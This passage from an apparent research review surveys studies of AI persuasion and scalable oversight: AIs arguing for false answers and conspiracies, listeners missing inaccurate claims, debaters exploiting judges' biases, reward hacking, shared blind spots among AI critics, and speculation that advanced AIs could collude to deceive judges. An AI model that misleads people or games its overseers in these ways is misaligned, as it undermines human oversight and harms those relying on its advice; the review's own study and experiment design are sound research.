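The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Listeners were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

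A value model with 200 clauses gives an AI plenty to say. An audience could insist on short messages and long pauses. This would probably remove much of the AI's advantage over a human advocate, but it would also make the AI less persuasive when it was right.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger and earlier study, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. One of its methods was a small-scale version of Armstrong's search. At each turn the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a version of GPT-4o. Telling models to supply facts and evidence raised their effect by 27% compared with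 simply telling them to be persuasive. Using information about the listener added less than a point.

Where these training and prompting methods made an AI more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. This doesn't prove that people were persuaded by the inaccurate claims, since an AI pressed for more and more facts may run out of true ones. But a developer who trains for persuasion without checking accuracy separately should expect to lose some accuracy.

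### The same persuader on both sides

To compare how well people can be persuaded of true and false answers, researchers need questions with known answers, which questions of political opinion don't have. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human or AI persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned bonuses for persuading people.

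| Persuader | Correct answers when alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (partly different questions) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. However, people working alone were right more often than wrong, so a truthful persuader had fewer answers to correct than a deceptive one had to overturn. In net terms, Claude removed about 41% of the errors people would have made alone and turned about 22% of their correct answers into errors, so by this measure it was nearly twice as effective when truthful. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, it was about equally effective either way, multiplying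 them by 2.0 when truthful and dividing them by 1.9 when deceptive. DeepSeek was more effective when deceptive, with corresponding factors of 1.7 and 2.2.

The odds are the fairest measure of how strong the arguments were, but percentage points matter more to people adopting a value model, because they care about the outcome. If Claude argued for the right answer half the time, people would be correct on about 69% of questions, slightly less often than without hearing its arguments.

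People taking a quiz also usually lean towards the right answer before anyone speaks to them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) removed most of this advantage for the truth by asking Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

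Large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

Truth had a much clearer advantage when Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but promoting them now raised it by only 4.6. One reason is that the AI sometimes set out to defend a theory, began listing accurate facts, and ended up arguing against it. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or ended up arguing against them, even though it hadn't been told to be accurate. People believed their theory 14 points less after talking to GPT-5.2 when it was supposed to promote it. The three other leading models in that experiment promoted the theories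 readily and successfully.

The advantage for truth therefore came mainly from limits on what the AI would say, rather than from the listeners. This helps a developer who can make an AI honest, but an audience that can't tell whether its AI is honest can't count on the same protection. Accuracy didn't protect listeners completely either, because the AI could still persuade them somewhat by paltering, or using true statements to mislead.

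Costello and colleagues also reversed the effect by telling people that the AI had misled them and using another AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief then fell below its starting level. This correction required someone to know which claims were false, which is difficult with a value model.

### When knowing something helps

People may need more time to learn how reliable an adviser is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on science, logic and probability. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the third experiment, the AI adviser argued for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all of them. On the fifth, the AI argued against a correct answer that the participant felt about 95% sure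 of.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with a good record talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, and the one with a bad record 21%. When they weren't told the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. That 10-point difference is small enough to be chance, and it gives no sign that people had noticed which adviser was misleading them. Trust in the AI started high and fell only when people saw proof of its mistakes.

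People will have to judge a value model with little proof. An AI could build a good record on questions they can check, such as next year's hospital admissions, and they would reasonably trust it more. Jones and colleagues found that this trust carries over to answers that don't deserve it. In their first experiment, an adviser gave four correct answers, then a wrong answer to a question people felt unsure about. It persuaded them in 96% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases.

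True claims were more persuasive than false ones when people began with a firm opinion. On the first question of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of people who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This advantage disappeared on the questions people were least sure about, and in the third experiment when the AI stated an answer without arguing for it. A conversation seems to help people who already know something about the question, because their knowledge makes a false argument less convincing. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, a gap that may be due to chance.

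An adviser would struggle to convince the family that they didn't care about the grandmother, because they know how they feel about her. They don't know how a town they have never lived in will suit them in their twelfth year there, so an adviser could mislead them about that more easily. A value model from an advanced AI is likely to be most useful where it goes beyond what people could have worked out for themselves, but that is also where they are least likely to resist a false argument.

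### From facts to values

Researchers usually can't mark moral advice wrong, but they can see whether people follow it whichever way it points. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice that ChatGPT had written on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them the same question. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. People's judgments moved towards whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. However, a 2026 study by Landes, Francis and Everett, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, concludes that people defer to AI on moral questions, "but not blindly".

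People also think highly of AI advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas with answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher. The participants rated the AI's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. An AI trained on people's ratings ought to be good at winning approval, but these ratings can't show whether the people who wrote in with the dilemmas would have been better off following its advice.

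The closest thing so far to an AI proposing a group's values is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. One language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to write new drafts.

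Tessler and colleagues' machine searched for statements that people would endorse, though on a small scale. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided after the discussion. That preference is modest, and the members wrote their own opinions first and could object to every draft. But the agreement alone doesn't show whether people learned from one another or drifted towards a well-written compromise. Tessler and colleagues could have learned more by giving some groups a statement that misrepresented a minority and seeing whether that minority still endorsed it.

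There is some reason to worry that it might. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers, as raters do in RLHF, and then explain their choice. Four times for each person, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person, shown the answer they had rejected about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised it as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

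Few people care much which of two paragraphs about Lucifer is better. They notice swaps more often when the subject is their own moral and political views. In earlier experiments that Wu summarises, people caught between a third and a half of such swaps. But some still defended positions they had just argued against, and in one experiment, reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

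An AI that proposes a value model will naturally start by telling people what it has understood, for example that clause 14 is based on something they said. If it got something wrong, by accident or on purpose, many people might accept the mistake and then supply reasons for it. Some participants in the moral graph study could have accepted their values cards in the same way. An easy remedy is for people to write down what they care about before they talk to the AI, and keep the copy somewhere it can't edit.

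### An experiment on whole value models

Waiting may be another easy protection. Hackenburg and colleagues retested their participants five to ten months after the political conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A country could therefore vote on a value model, keep the AI quiet for most of a year, and vote again. The effect of good arguments would presumably fade along with that of bad ones, and some of the AI's influence would remain. But a majority that existed only because of a skillful presentation might well disappear.

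All of these experiments concern single answers, opinions or statements. Nobody has tested whether people will adopt a whole value model that they would later reject.

Researchers could test this by offering volunteers an AI assistant that would run their calendar and a small household budget for six months. Each volunteer would first write down, without using AI, what matters to them and how they would settle 40 conflicts, such as whether to spend an evening with a friend or work an extra shift. The researchers would seal these answers, then prepare two value models for each person, each a couple of pages long. One would fit the sealed answers. The other would read just as well, but two or three of its clauses would together lead the assistant to sacrifice something the person had ranked near the top.

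Each volunteer would see one of the two models, chosen at random, with either a plain summary or an AI arguing for it, and would accept or refuse. To make the choice real, one in ten of those who accepted would get the assistant, with a person ready to step in. The rest would never use the assistant, so it couldn't change what they wanted. Six months later, when most of the persuasion should have worn off, researchers would show them their sealed answers and a full record of what the assistant would have done, and ask whether they still wanted it. Researchers would also ask the people who had refused, since people can turn down a good model too.

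With about 3,100 volunteers across the four groups, the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between how much the AI's arguments helped the sound models and the flawed ones. It would test only flaws that researchers had thought of, and a more capable AI might easily come up with flaws they hadn't.

The acceptance rates could then replace the invented figures for the adviser. Suppose that, with the plain summary, people accepted 80% of the sound models and 20% of the flawed ones, so that an accepted model had an 80% chance of being sound. If the AI's arguments added 15 percentage points for the sound models and 2 for the flawed ones, that chance would be 81%, and letting the AI argue would do no harm. If they added 15 points for both, the chance would fall to 73%, and people would do better to decide before hearing the AI's arguments.

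## Can judges with AI help find the flaw in a proposal?

People's approval of a proposal can be nearly worthless as evidence when a persuasive AI argues for it, but it might be worth more if a second AI argues against the first. Researchers test this on questions with known answers so they can count how often the judge is right. An early paper, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on difficult tasks than either the assistant or the people did alone.

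Most experiments since then have compared debate with a lone AI adviser that argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser would score 50%.

### Judges who haven't read the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested people on two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs could read. The AIs could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. People got 60% of the questions right without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% when AIs debated the answer. In an earlier study, readers who had the text scored 89% on questions from the same difficult set.

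Khan and colleagues also made their AIs more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and use the one that seemed most convincing. AI judges were less accurate with a more persuasive adviser, but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Searching for approval causes the problem in Armstrong's argument, but in these debates it helped judges choose the right answer because the debater defending that answer gained more from it.

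This depends on the genuine quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story that supports the wrong answer, and the judge would be unable to tell.

### Judges who lack the skill

A judge can also have all the relevant information and still be unable to work out the answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied both this situation and the one where the judge lacks information. They used nine sets of questions and AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Some sets hid an article from the judge, while others, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, gave the judge the same information as the debaters.

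Judges consistently did better with debate than with a single adviser. But debate gave them a clear advantage over answering alone only when there was an article they couldn't see. On the other questions, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest judge did worse with it than alone.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges found the adviser equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. An AI that sincerely believes in a flawed value model would be in the same position. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges became much better at noticing its mistakes, though they also doubted more of its correct answers.

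Two newer studies used human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. The AIs could cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. A single AI adviser lowered accuracy slightly overall, and when it argued against a correct answer, people abandoned that answer about half the time.

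In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. They didn't give the debaters a hidden text.

| Study | What the judges lacked | Accuracy with a lone adviser | Accuracy with debate |
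|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise and the AIs' sources | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Expertise | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The sizes of these gains aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different AIs and different questions. The last figure, 57.6%, isn't clearly better than chance, because only about 90 people judged those debates. Debate seems to have undone much of the damage from the false beliefs without making people reliable.

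Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judges' verdicts in a vote that gave confident judges more weight. The groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results.

Judges also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as needless jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. But an AI trained to win debates would also learn to use rhetoric that sways its judges.

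### Which of these is judging a value model like?

People judging a value model can read all of it but can't work out how a powerful AI would act on it. They are more like judges who lack skill than judges who lack information, and debate has helped the unskilled judges less.

Part of the problem does resemble the hidden story. The AI may have read thousands of interviews with villagers, or records of what happened when other villages emptied. A debater can quote from these, and software can check that the quotes are real. But no records from 2050 exist yet, so a country should expect debate to help more with claims about the evidence than with forecasts.

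The debates in these experiments were also short. In the studies by Carro and Khan, each AI wrote at most 100 or 150 words per turn. We can learn little from such short debates about the long arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which neither side can find the error.

### What makes a critic useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge who can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One AI attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker AI decided whether the answer was correct.

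The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, mainly by reducing judges' approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge also did less of its own checking. In one of them, the judge had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it had started summarising the critic's opinion instead.

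A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Using a good critic would therefore take few resources. But a judge can check a program by working through an example, whereas checking a clause about villages may require a forecast that nobody can test. Elasky and colleagues say they haven't shown that their result carries over to tasks like that.

Weak judges may also do better when the two AIs cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs resolved their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. This raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% compared with debate. Stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse, so they seem to learn something from watching the AIs argue against each other.

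As AIs improve, the gap between them and their judges will grow. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how debate results change with the abilities of the judge and the debater, using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On its main set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge.

That is good news if people can improve the judge. Engels and colleagues considered a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. If the last AI is 400 Elo points above the first, a gap at which the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven, they estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time even with the best number of steps. The rate falls for stronger systems. These estimates come from curves fitted to existing models and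 assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Training AIs through debate has had mixed results so far. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues present what they describe as the first evidence that AIs trained this way exploit flaws in their reward less than AIs trained with a standard method in which an AI judge rates the answers. They also cite a project in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

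### AI research that people can measure, and AI research that experts must judge

AIs could also do research on value models, and people would then have to decide whether the research was any good. Two studies from 2026 used very different ways of deciding.

In a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AIs found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measured. The study's revised title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes it clearer that the result is limited to known problems. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

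For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the AIs' best. The conditions weren't quite equal, because the humans had only one attempt. The AIs could try again because they had good measurements of their results.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, for which no benchmark existed. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers graded the work and rejected both results because the agents had made no substantial progress on the research questions.

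Benchmarks gave the AIs in the first study a target and let people trust a method without following the reasoning behind it. In the second study, no measurement existed, so expert judges supplied the standard. They had worked on the same questions, so they could tell when competent-looking work hadn't answered them. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors may harshly judge an approach unlike their own.

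A value model has no original authors in this sense, because nobody has yet worked out the right one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research of this kind could produce results that look compelling but contain systematic errors that both people and AIs miss, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work.

### Would AI critics miss the same flaws?

A debate can't expose a flaw that neither debater notices, and AIs with similar training may overlook similar things.

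*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Pairs of models did so more often if both were accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or a basic design.

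Suppose a critic misses 30% of the flaws in value models. Three critics who miss flaws independently would all miss only 0.3³, or about 3%. But suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to all AIs with similar training, and each critic misses one in eight of the rest. Each critic still misses 30% overall, yet all three now miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%.

Adding more critics of the same kind would hardly reduce this further.

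Juries of AIs seem to have this problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on marking answers right or wrong, the best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge had been confidently wrong, and a jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. The answer key may be wrong in some of these 82 cases, but probably far from all.

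Voting may be a poor way to use several critics, however. If only one critic sees a flaw, a majority vote discards the objection, while a panel that reads every critic's objections can still act on it. For example, in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked eleven AI systems to review them. The best system found 71 of the errors, and all eleven together found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the improvement came from using different systems.

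Even so, the systems tended to miss some of the same errors. If each had missed errors independently at its own overall rate, the chance of all eleven missing any particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

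This is worrying for value models because a draft that leaves out something people care about may contain nothing false or strange for a critic to attack. Human critics might notice the omission if it matters in their own lives. For example, a villager is more likely than an AI to notice that a draft never mentions funerals and ask why.

A panel that collects every objection from several critics could also spend most of its time on false alarms. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody measured how many of the other comments were right.

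In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the same model served as both proposer and critic, and the critic still caught many of the proposer's mistakes. So a critic can be useful even if its training was similar to the proposer's. But when the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a bad answer rather than invented a fault in a good one, as we would expect if the two shared blind spots.

Mixing models can help the judges as well. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss each debate. When the judges were all copies of one model, those in the minority were more likely to change their answer when it was right than when it was wrong. With a mixture of models, the reverse was true.

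### Planting flaws in value models

Nobody has measured how often people find the flaw in a value model, with or without AI help. Litvak's method would suit this question well.

Researchers could collect 25 plausible value models of a few pages each and plant a flaw in a copy of each. Some flaws would be clauses that sound kind but have terrible consequences, like the clause about the yearly survey. Others would be rules that reward people for making threats, as PCEV does. PCEV itself would be too easy to spot, since AIs have probably read about it. At least a third of the flaws should be omissions.

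Questions of value normally lack an answer key, so the researchers would also need to establish that each planted flaw is a flaw by the audience's own standards. Before the test, they could describe each flaw and its consequences to a separate sample of people from the same population, without any AI arguing either way. They would use only the flaws that at least nine in ten of these people considered a good reason to refuse the draft.

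Panels of five people would then each read one flawed draft and one unaltered draft, taken from different pairs, without knowing how many were flawed. The researchers would assign each panel at random to one of four conditions:

- no AI help;
- an AI that defends the draft;
- the same defender and a critic from the same developer;
- the same defender and a critic from a different developer.

Neither AI would be told about the flaw, so the test would show how well critics catch honest errors. In a harder version, the defender would be told where the flaw was and rewarded for getting the draft adopted.

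A panel would get credit only for identifying the bad or missing clause and explaining the harm it would cause. Otherwise a panel that refused everything would get a perfect score. The researchers would also count how often panels refused the unaltered drafts, because a critic that makes people afraid of every proposal is of little use.

With about 100 panels in each condition, or 2,000 people in total, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of flaws found. If the critic from a different developer did much better than the one from the same developer, shared blind spots would be a serious problem, and a country would have good reason to insist on outside critics. If panels with a defender did worse than panels with no AI at all, people should read a draft before any AI explains it to them.

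The planted flaws could also help to estimate how many real ones remain, an approach that Litvak suggests for research papers. Suppose panels find 80% of the planted flaws of a certain type, and also find 12 flaws of that type that nobody planted. The drafts then probably contained about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real flaws of that type, of which three remain. The true number could easily be higher, because the people who wrote the drafts had already missed the real flaws, which may therefore be harder to find than the planted ones. If panels never find a certain type of flaw, the method gives no estimate, because it divides zero by zero. If that happened with omissions, the drafts could be missing any number of things that people care about.
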